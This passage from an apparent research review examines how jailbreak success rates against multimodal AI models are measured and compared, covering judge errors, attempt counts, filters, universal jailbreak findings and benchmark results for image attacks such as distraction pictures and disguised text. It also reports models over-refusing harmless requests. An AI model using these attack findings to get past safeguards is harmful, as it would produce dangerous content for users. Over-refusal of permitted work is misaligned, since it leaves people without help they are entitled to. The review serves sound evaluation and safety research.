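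This result is therefore good evidence about one way of building images. If none of 30 images built by one method misleads a second model, the true transfer rate for that method is probably below about 10%, by the same reasoning that applies to a test with no failures. Images built by another method could transfer more often. But a single image that reliably raises the second model's rate of harmful answers above the baseline is enough to show that transfer is possible.

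The models may still share weaknesses despite this negative result. Gupta and colleagues built text attacks on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others from the same set. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. They argue that image attacks transfer less easily than text attacks because each model represents images internally in its own way.

The choice of models probably matters too. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks on the Prismatic models, so it is unknown whether the newer images would have worked on those models.

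Failed transfers to closed models are especially hard to interpret. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) studied models that choose the best picture from a set, and searched for extra pictures that change the choice when added. The pictures that worked best on an open model changed Claude Opus 5.5's choice only 3.3 percentage points more often than random pictures did (95% confidence interval −2.5 to 9.2). Opus also changed its choice in 18% of cases when simply asked again, which could hide a small effect. The study could not search for pictures that work on Opus itself, so it does not conclude that closed models are insensitive to such pictures.

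## What counts as a failure, and when two attack success rates can be compared

If one model has an attack success rate of 40% and another has 20%, the first is not necessarily easier to attack. The two tests may have used different harmful requests, attacks, numbers of attempts or judges, and one of the models may have had a filter around it. When a test allows several attempts, researchers usually count a request as a success if any attempt works. For *n* requests and *k* attempts at each,

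attack success rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *J*(*i*, *j*)

where *J*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the judge counts the answer to attempt *j* at request *i* as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The rate is then a share of requests rather than of attempts, and it rises with *k*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing rates with different *k* to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

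### The requests and the attack

The same model can look much safer on one set of requests than on another. Even without an attack, LLaVA 1.6 gave harmful answers to 21% of the requests in one set used by Cui and colleagues and 80% in another.

Some requests used to test models for harmful answers are not harmful, so a model that answers them may be doing nothing wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, and with up to 94% in some categories. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

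The choice of attack matters as much. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 20 models the same 200 harmful requests in several forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests in plain text, 3–5.5% when they appeared as text on an unrelated picture, and 86% with a text jailbreak. Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of two models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave harmful answers more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in plain text (29%), but much less often with the text jailbreak (21%).

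### The number of attempts

More attempts raise the attack success rate even when the model has not changed. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, which reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. But the new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

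Repeating a request can be nearly as effective as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 requests 50 times without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful. The earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on this model with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak tested with many attempts should at least succeed on more requests than plain repetition does.

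The single-attempt rate does not determine the rate over many attempts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 20% of single attempts. If it always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the others, the rate stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. If every attempt at every request has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts per request raise the rate to 89%. A test that allows retries should therefore report the rate for several values of *k*, the number of attempts allowed per request.

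Trying several versions of an attack also adds attempts. Tan and colleagues tested five versions of an attack that puts the request into a short picture story. On GPT-5.1, each version alone succeeded 2.5% to 26% of the time, but at least one of the five worked for 39% of the requests.

### The system around the model

A test of a commercial product often measures a filter as well as a model. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, tested five models on requests that are harmful only when combined with an image, such as a picture of a banknote with the text "I am going to print a million of these." They used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose filter rejected some of the requests, and they left those cases out of GPT-5's results.

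How a study treats blocked requests can change its attack success rate considerably. Suppose a filter blocks 25 of 100 requests and the model gives harmful answers to 6 of the other 75. The rate is 8% if the study leaves out the blocked requests and 6% if it counts them as safe. The 6% rate describes the product, which is the model with its filter. Without the filter, the model's rate could be from 6% to 31%, depending on how it would have answered the blocked requests. Leaving out the blocked requests also makes comparisons with other models less fair, because the filter probably blocks the most openly harmful requests and the other models still receive those.

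### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge correctly flags 9% of all answers and wrongly flags another 9%, so the reported rate is 18%. If 30% of a second model's answers are harmful, its reported rate is 27% + 7% = 34%. The second model is three times as likely to give a harmful answer, but its reported rate is less than twice as high.

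In general, if the judge flags a share *t* of harmful answers and a share *f* of harmless ones, a true rate *α* gives an expected reported rate of

*r* = *tα* + *f*(1−*α*)

Solving for *α* gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*α* = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the two models above, this gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10% and (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 30%. The correction fails if *t* equals *f*, because the judge's verdicts then contain no information about which answers are harmful.

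Researchers have to estimate *t* and *f* from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is

[*r*(1−*r*)/*n* + (1−*α*)²·*f*(1−*f*)/*m*₀ + *α*²·*t*(1−*t*)/*m*₁] / (*t*−*f*)²

where *n* is the number of answers in the test, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers with human labels. With 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for the corrected 30% runs from about 24% to 36%, even if the test itself is unlimited in size. For the corrected 10%, it runs from about 3% to 17%.

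### How accurate judges are on multimodal answers

Tan and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels on 2,869 answers. A majority vote of the judges wrongly flagged 23.4% of harmless answers and missed 42.2% of harmful ones. The judges did better on clearly harmful answers than on harmless answers about sensitive subjects. The table shows how these error rates would affect a test's results if they applied throughout.

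| True rate | Reported if the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% | Reported if the judge catches 58% and wrongly flags 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 23% |
| 10% | 18% | 27% |
| 30% | 34% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |

With the less accurate judge, true attack success rates of 10% and 30% appear only 7 percentage points apart. This judge underestimates rates above about 36% and overestimates lower ones.

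Other studies found better agreement with people. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 93.4% of 3,840 answers in ten languages. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) reports 80% to 92% agreement for a smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 50 answers from each of three tests. But a judge can have high agreement with people and still miss most of the harmful answers, because those are often rare. If 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer harmless agrees with people 95% of the time. Noe and colleagues' two judges agreed better with people when given a reference answer to compare with, but still missed many unsafe answers. The human raters also agreed with each other less on multimodal answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.68) than on text-only ones (0.81).

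Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change the measured rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same text answers under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm in the same way. The share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six models under test, looked safer than GLM-5 with one wording (5.8% compared with 7.9%) and less safe with another (16.8% compared with 15.0%). The rate for requests for copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the test, changed by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so it is unclear which wording was most accurate.

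### Errors that add up or differ between models

Allowing many attempts gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, attacks on a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a reported success rate of 63% over 100 attempts. Correcting that rate with the single-answer values of *t* and *f* would be wrong, because those values don't describe the judge's errors over a series of attempts.

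*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in text-only attacks. People labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This sample was unusually difficult because it excluded the obvious refusals that the first judge had already marked as safe. But the flagged answers determine an attack's success rate. In one comparison, an attack that allows up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

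A judge can also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet their reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second model's. In practice, two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

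Correcting two models' scores with the same *t* and *f* can then make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for accuracy on biology questions, where the same formula applies. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. That was too wide to show which model was more accurate, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

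### Partly harmful answers and misread images

Studies also give their judges different definitions of a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* treats partial compliance as harmful, even when the answer includes warnings or its instructions would not work. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored whether an answer would be useful to someone with a harmful aim. If a model fully complies with 10 of 100 requests and partly complies with another 20, the attack success rate is 10% if only full compliance counts and 30% if partial compliance counts too.

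A multimodal model can also give a harmless answer because it misunderstood the picture. If it mistakes nails for earrings, it may miss the danger in a request to swallow them. *MMJailBench* (2026) therefore reports a second attack success rate for only the requests the model understood. Suppose a model misreads 50 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 50. Its overall rate is 10%, but its rate on the requests it understood is 20%, and better image recognition could make it less safe. Models can differ greatly in how often they misread images. Noe and colleagues scored image recognition separately and found that InternVL3 misread up to 22.5% of the images, while the commercial models recognised most of them.

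### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but is useless. Tan and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects to measure how much of a low attack success rate comes from refusing everything sensitive. When requests appeared as text on an unrelated picture, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5% for plain text. It also refused 49% of the harmless requests in that form, up from 28% for plain text. The image made the model more reluctant in general, so the lower attack success rate does not show that it recognised harm better.

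An attack success rate does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the two rates can vary almost independently. Across 21 language models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.03. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests, and Airavata, which refused the most, still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Shayegani and colleagues found that adding a general safety instruction made Qwen3-VL refuse 40.3% of harmless requests in one test, but did not reliably prevent it from marking harmful targets on images.

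Counting refusals is not enough either, because a short "no" and a helpful explanation are both safe answers. Noe and colleagues used a five-point scale on which 1 and 2 are unsafe, 3 is safe but useless, and 4 and 5 are safe and useful. For the open models, adding an image hardly changed the share of unsafe answers, but many useful answers became short and useless. The raters also marked some refusals as unsafe for doing nothing to discourage a harmful plan.

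### Whether the failure is real, and whether the image caused it

Tests of perception can also count correct answers as failures. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered the picture, the wording or both, and looked for wrong answers. Altering a question can change its right answer, so a changed response is not always an error. Before seeing the model's response, an AI judge checked whether the original answer was still correct.

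The check confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the right answer had changed, and the rest were mostly invalid inputs or correct answers in different words. Human reviewers agreed with about 89% to 95% of the confirmed failures they sampled. The raw count overstated the number of failures by 39% when the researchers made variants without filters to remove unsuitable ones, and by 23% when they used the filters. Comparing the two methods by raw counts would therefore have favoured the worse one.

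When a model fails after changes to both the picture and the text, either change alone might be enough to cause the failure. Attributing the failure to the combination requires testing each change separately. In one example, a model said that some donuts were brown. It gave the same answer when only the shading of the picture changed and when only the wording of the question changed, but it said "yellow" when both changed.

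Duan and colleagues rejected 22.5% of 110,152 apparent failures on such combinations of two changes. Checking the combined input ruled out 19.7%, and testing each change separately ruled out only another 2.8%. The 2.8% understates the value of the separate tests, because the method had already used them to choose combinations in which each change alone left the answer correct. Even among the confirmed failures for which the models' scores were available, only 16.5% went beyond what adding the two separate effects would predict. In the rest, each change pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and their combined effect was enough to produce it.

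Jailbreak experiments need the same controls. When Tan and colleagues presented their picture stories as text alone, the attack kept much of its success rate, and for some models the rate was as high or higher. The story therefore explains much of the attack's success, and comparing the picture stories only with plain requests would have overstated the effect of the images.

### Minimum conditions for a fair comparison

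One harmful answer that people have checked is enough to show that a model can fail. To show that one model fails more often than another, or that one attack works better than another, a study needs at least the following:

- **The same requests.** People should have checked that complying would really be harmful, and nobody should have chosen the requests because one of the models failed them.
- **The same effort by the attacker.** Each model should face the same kinds of attack, with the same number of attempts and versions. A comparison of attacks should include the plain request, repeated equally often. If the claim is about images, it should also include text-only versions.
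- **The same level of system.** The study should compare models with models or products with products, and report blocked requests separately.
- **The same definition of harm, and a judge whose errors are known.** People should label a sample of answers from each model and each attack, including answers that the judge passed as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each.
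- **The rate of refusals on matched harmless requests**, along with the share of images that each model misread.
- **An interval for the difference.** With 100 requests per model, a difference between 20% and 30% has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 22 percentage points, even with a perfect judge. With 300 requests, it is about 3 to 17. Comparing the models request by request can narrow the interval, while uncertainty about the judge widens it.

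## Whether every model falls to the same kinds of attack

The claim that all AI models can be jailbroken can mean that every model is vulnerable to some attack, or that a single attack works on every model. People often confuse the two. If one attack succeeds on 80% of requests to model A and on none to model B, and another attack does the reverse, then both models are vulnerable but neither attack works on both.

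If *r*(*a*, *m*) is the success rate of attack *a* on model *m*, every model is vulnerable when this number is high:

min over *m* of [max over *a* of *r*(*a*, *m*)]

It is the rate for the most resistant model when it faces the attack that works best on it. One attack works everywhere when a different number is high:

max over *a* of [min over *m* of *r*(*a*, *m*)]

This is the best rate that any single attack achieves on all the models. It can never exceed the other number. In the example, this rate is 0% and the other number is 80%.

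Testers can show that every model is vulnerable by finding one reliable attack for each, even if they use a different attack each time and keep trying until something works. Showing that one attack works on every model is harder, because testers have to try the same method on each, account for how each model behaves without an attack, and report the lowest result. They also have to define the kind of attack fairly narrowly, because a category as broad as "pictures with text in them" could include a different successful attack for each model.

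### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

The best evidence that every model is vulnerable comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often with their developers. The institute reports finding a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had examined. "Universal" again means that a jailbreak works across requests, not across models. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

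The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one model, using a weakness that was already public. The other took more than seven hours and required a new attack. If the public attack had worked on both models, the expert would not have needed the seven hours. The comparison therefore supports the claim that every model is vulnerable, but counts against the claim that they are all vulnerable to the same attack.

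The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject of the request and on access to the model. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that it took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

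It is unclear how much of this applies to images. The institute's account of its safeguard tests does not mention images, which appear only in a separate test of how well models help novices with laboratory problems. The finding shows that leading models, most of which accept images, can be jailbroken, but not that an image is enough to do it.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers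 lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the testers had still found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined. No post listed on the institute's blog through October 2026 announces a study of image jailbreaks.

Other testers have reported models that withstood attack. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a hundredfold gap between models. These results do not contradict the institute's, because a model that withstands attacks on one budget may break under a larger one.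 But they make the cost of jailbreaking a model more informative than the fact that every model can be jailbroken.

### Five text attacks on 18 models

When testers try attacks on each model until one works, the models face different attacks, so it is hard to tell whether they share a weakness. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used the same five jailbreak methods on 18 language models, with requests covering six subjects, including privacy, illegal activity and misinformation. Several of the models accept only text, so the results are not evidence about images.

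Without an attack, 17 of the 18 models gave harmful answers at similar rates, between 0% and 4.3% of the requests. With the five attack methods, the rates ranged from 0.07% to 45%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | No attack | Five jailbreak methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.3% | 18.0% |
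| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave harmful answers less often when attacked than when not, though for two of them the drop is small enough to be due to chance. The wording of a known jailbreak may itself make a model more likely to refuse.

The same thing happened with requests about hazardous science. Without an attack, the models gave harmful answers to roughly a quarter of them. Under attack, the rate stayed low for the Claude models but passed 50% for several others, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Similar behaviour on direct requests therefore doesn't reliably predict similar behaviour under attack.

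These figures combine all five methods. A model with a 5% failure rate might fail about 5% of the time on each method, or never fail on four of them and fail 25% of the time on the fifth. The results show that the five methods combined work better on some models than on others, but not whether any single method works equally well on all of them.

### Five kinds of image attack on 15 models

In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use images and reported the results for each attack method separately. They collected 7,826 harmful requests and used five published methods to produce 47,524 attack samples, each with an image and text. They then tested nine open models and six commercial ones on 1,100 samples per method, 20 on each of 55 subjects, and used an automated judge to decide which answers were harmful.

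One method alters the image's pixels and rewords the request, and another uses a conversation that includes generated pictures. The other three put text into the image. One disguises the request, another presents it as a diagram, and the third surrounds it with distracting pictures. The table gives the range of attack success rates.

| Kind of attack | Nine open models | Six commercial models | Most resistant model |
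|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 6–77% | 66–83% | LLaVA 1.6 (6%) |
| Diagram | 19–85% | 37–71% | Gemma 4 (19%) |
| Disguised text | 74–99% | 3–85% | Claude Opus 4.7 (3%) |
| Altered pixels and wording | 22–68% | 8–49% | Claude Opus 4.6 (8%) |
| Conversation with pictures | 19–73% | 9–53% | Claude Opus 4.6 (9%) |

Every model was vulnerable to at least one method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best by this measure, but distraction still succeeded against it 66% of the time. No single method succeeded more than 19% of the time on all 15 models. These percentages are the two numbers defined earlier, and they are good evidence that every model is vulnerable but much weaker evidence that one attack works on all of them.

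Distraction usually worked on the commercial models, with success rates of 66% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75% to 78% on three releases of Claude Opus, 79% on GPT-5.4, and 83% on GPT-5.5. These six models come from only three developers, so they are not six independent cases.

Disguised text succeeded at least 74% of the time on every open model, but its success rate on the commercial models ranged from 85% for GPT-5.5 to 3% for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who had tested only the open models would probably have called the attack universal. With 1,100 samples per model, chance would normally move a rate by no more than 3 points in either direction.

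A model's average can hide such differences. Across the five methods, the average success rate was almost the same on Claude Opus 4.6 (44%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (43%). But disguised text succeeded 56% of the time on Opus 4.6 and 3% on Opus 4.7, while altered pixels and wording succeeded 8% of the time on Opus 4.6 and 44% on Opus 4.7.

### Whether the weaknesses are shared

Gallivanone and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities at least partly reflect weaknesses that the models share in their structure or training. Their main argument is that samples generated with open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates above 20% in most cases (25 of the 30 combinations of a commercial model and a method).

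The full set of results only partly supports the idea that every model falls to the same kinds of attack. Differences between methods account for about 35% of the variation in the 75 success rates, and differences between models for about 19%. The remaining 46% depends on the particular combination of method and model, with sampling noise explaining less than 1%. If all the models had the same weaknesses and differed only in the overall strength of their safeguards, that remaining share would be small. Some methods are clearly stronger overall, but which one works best depends largely on the model. Disguised text did best on eight models, distraction on five and diagrams on two.

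The paper also gives no baseline to compare with the 20% threshold. Models might answer some of the requests, such as those for medical, legal or financial advice, without any attack. But a high baseline is unlikely to explain the results for distraction, because Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers 78% of the time with distraction and only 8% and 9% of the time with two other methods covering the same subjects.

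Gallivanone and colleagues compared 13 attack methods in a small trial on one open model and kept five, aiming for a high success rate with a reasonable amount of computation. This selection doesn't undermine the finding that every model is vulnerable, since a real attacker would also choose the best tools. But it means that the typical published attack probably works less often, and on fewer models, than these five.

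The samples came from attacks on six of the nine open models. After early tests, Gallivanone and colleagues generated more samples with the four models whose samples transferred best, which probably raised the success rates on other models. But nobody adapted the samples to the commercial models. An attacker who did might have succeeded more often, so a low success rate does not show that a model resists every attack of that kind.

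Some methods seem to depend more than others on the models used to generate the samples. Disguised text succeeded 85% of the time on the six models that supplied the samples and 61% of the time on the nine that did not. For diagrams, the success rate fell from 78% to 59%, but for distraction it rose from 60% to 66%. Distraction therefore seems to exploit something that many models have in common, rather than a peculiarity of the source models. A shared weakness is more plausible for content that any capable model can read than for pixel changes, which often fail to transfer.

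Hard refusals counted as failed attacks. They were much more common with the Claude models than with the GPT models or Gemini, which may explain part of Claude's resistance to disguised text. Without filters, the models might look more alike. But hard refusals cannot explain why distraction worked on all six commercial models.

The judge may have made mistakes in the other direction. Nobody checked its verdicts by hand, and Gallivanone and colleagues warn that models often mix harmful content into long answers that are otherwise harmless. Models that nearly always answer therefore tend to score worse. The researchers suggest this is one reason the GPT models look less robust than Claude.

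For disguised text, the percentages for individual subjects in 12 of the 15 models could not have come from the standard 1,100 samples, so these models were apparently tested on a different selection. The two extremes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are not affected, because their figures fit the standard set.

The success rate of disguised text against Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 43% but varied widely by subject. It was below 5% on four groups of subjects, including privacy and physical harm, but 93% or more on intellectual property and on professional advice and manipulation. A filter that covers only some subjects could produce this pattern, as the AI Security Institute has found with safeguards designed for a single type of misuse. The different selection of samples may also have contributed.

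### The same methods under stricter scoring

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, tested distraction and disguised text on ten slightly older models. They rated how harmful and detailed each answer was and how well it matched the request. An attack counted as a success only if the answer reached a minimum score on all three, so a harmful but vague answer did not count.

Distraction succeeded on all ten models, but only 10% to 48% of the time. Its lowest rate was on GPT-5, where five other methods succeeded 4% to 6% of the time. Success rates for disguised text ranged from 0.3% to 55%. In both studies, distraction is the more consistent method on recent models, but the studies report different success rates for each method. Both studies tested three of the same open models.

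| Model | Distraction: Jia and colleagues | Distraction: Gallivanone and colleagues | Disguised text: Jia and colleagues | Disguised text: Gallivanone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38% | 75% | 35% | 88% |
| Kimi-VL | 39% | 58% | 10% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 26% | 39% | 0.3% | 76% |

The stricter definition of success probably explains part of the gap. The samples also differed, and Gallivanone and colleagues had generated theirs partly with these same three models. The largest differences suggest that "disguised text" covers different attacks. In the test by Jia and colleagues, DeepSeek-VL2's answers to disguised text scored an average of only 1.2 out of 5 for matching the request, so the model seems not to have understood the request in the image. If so, the attack's 0.3% success rate reflects that failure rather than good safeguards.

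The same may be true of LLaVA 1.6, the only model in *PHANTOM* on which distraction did badly. Jia and colleagues tested its predecessor, LLaVA 1.5, without any added defence. Distraction never succeeded and disguised text succeeded 0.7% of the time, but two other methods reached 15% and 20%. Distraction succeeded at least 39% of the time on every model in *PHANTOM* except LLaVA 1.6. An attack that requires a model to read well can fail on the weakest models and still be a problem for all the newer ones.

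Jia and colleagues also added 13 different filters, one at a time, to GPT-4o and repeated four of the attacks. Without a filter, disguised text succeeded 57% of the time and distraction 23%. A filter called QGuard cut the success rate of disguised text to 0.1%, but that of distraction only to 19%. Another, JailGuard, cut the rate for distraction to 3% but left disguised text at 56%. With every filter, at least one of the four attacks still succeeded at least 14% of the time. A very low success rate for one attack, like Claude Opus 4.7's for disguised text, could therefore come from a single safeguard against that attack, so it is weak evidence of how the model would fare against others.

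### Whether text in images is a common weakness

In *PHANTOM*, the most successful method on each of the 15 models was one of the three that put text into the image. Gallivanone and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training covers text in images poorly. But these methods also disguise or rearrange the request, which may be why they work.

*MMJailBench* separated these factors by giving 16 models the same 272 harmful requests in every combination of six wordings, five kinds of accompanying picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (typed or shown as text in an image). On average, typed instructions produced harmful answers 51% of the time and instructions in an image 41%. Leaving out the cases that the models misread hardly changed the gap. Moving a request into a picture therefore made these models safer on average, so it is not an attack that works on every model. The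 gap ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50 for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5.

With identical inputs, the overall rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 78% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have helped its score, but the rates for the other 15 models still ranged from 9% to 78%. Wording mattered far more for some models than others. The gap between the most and least effective wording was 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 91 for Qwen2.5-VL.

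The content of the accompanying picture had the most general effect. With no picture, the average success rate was 35%. A picture of an authorisation document raised it to 48%, and the four other kinds of relevant picture raised it by 8 to 10 points. Blank images, random noise and nature scenes added about 2 points at most, so the models were responding to the picture's content rather than its presence. The benchmark's makers describe the effect as consistently positive across models, though generally smaller than that of wording. It cannot have been large on GPT-5, whose rate stayed near 2% with all five kinds of relevant picture.

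## Whether differences between models hold across releases, languages and tests

When models receive the same harmful requests, some give harmful answers far more often than others. A ranking based on these differences is useful for choosing a model only if it holds for developers' next releases, in other languages, with other raters and on other kinds of tests.

### Two releases from four developers

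The longest comparison on one fixed set of prompts comes from Appen, which supplies AI training data. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 experienced red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful answers) write 363 scenarios about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, for a total of 726 prompts. Seventeen raters scored the answers of four models from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

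In February 2026 the same team published a pooled analysis that added the successors of all four models. Twelve new raters scored the successors' answers to the same prompts, which brought the total to 82,256 ratings. The table shows the share of ratings above 1 and the share at 3 (moderately harmful) or higher.

| Family (older and newer release) | Any harm: older | Any harm: newer | Moderate or worse: older | Moderate or worse: newer |
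|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 and 4.5) | 10.7% | 19.1% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT (4o and 5) | 19.2% | 26.6% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| Qwen (VL Plus and Omni) | 38.6% | 33.9% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Pixtral (12B and Large) | 62.4% | 54.9% | 53.4% | 43.4% |

The families rank in the same order in all four columns, and for both text-only prompts and prompts with images. If the order of the new releases were random, it would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the old order.

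The rates were less stable. The share of answers rated harmful to any degree rose for Claude and GPT and fell for Qwen and Pixtral. For GPT, the direction of the change depends on how harm is defined. GPT-5 gave more mildly harmful answers than GPT-4o but fewer seriously harmful ones, with "extremely harmful" ratings falling from 5.2% to 1.4%.

The kind of input that worked best also changed between releases. Text-only prompts succeeded against GPT-4o about 30% of the time and prompts with images 8% or 9%, but for GPT-5 the two rates were almost equal. Against Qwen VL Plus, prompts with images succeeded about 14 percentage points more often than text-only prompts, and that gap nearly disappeared in Qwen Omni. Averaged over the four older models, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often (35% compared with 31%).

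The figures above come from the tables of ratings in the pooled analysis. Its main text gives different figures for the older models, including 72% for Pixtral 12B with images. Several of these match estimates from Van Doren and Ford's earlier statistical model, so they are probably not counts of ratings. They also contradict the statement beside them that text worked better on every older model. For Claude, the main text gives a rise of 10 percentage points, while the tables give 8.5.

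### Separating strict raters from harmful models

Raw percentages can mislead if some raters are stricter than others. The pooled analysis therefore used a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the effects of the AI model, the scenario and the rater at the same time. For each point *k* on the harm scale,

log[*P*(rating > *k*) / *P*(rating ≤ *k*)] = *m* + *s* + *r* − *c*ₖ

The term *m* depends on the AI model and on whether the prompt had an image, *s* on how provocative the scenario is, and *r* on how strict the rater is. The cut-offs *c*ₖ account for higher ratings being rarer. The analysis also allowed for raters' age and gender. It treated *s* and *r* as random effects, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero whose width it estimated. This keeps a few odd ratings from producing an extreme estimate for one rater or scenario.

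The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high for a rater one standard deviation stricter than average, and about 4.6 times as high for a scenario one standard deviation more provocative than average. The choice of scenarios therefore strongly affects any headline success rate.

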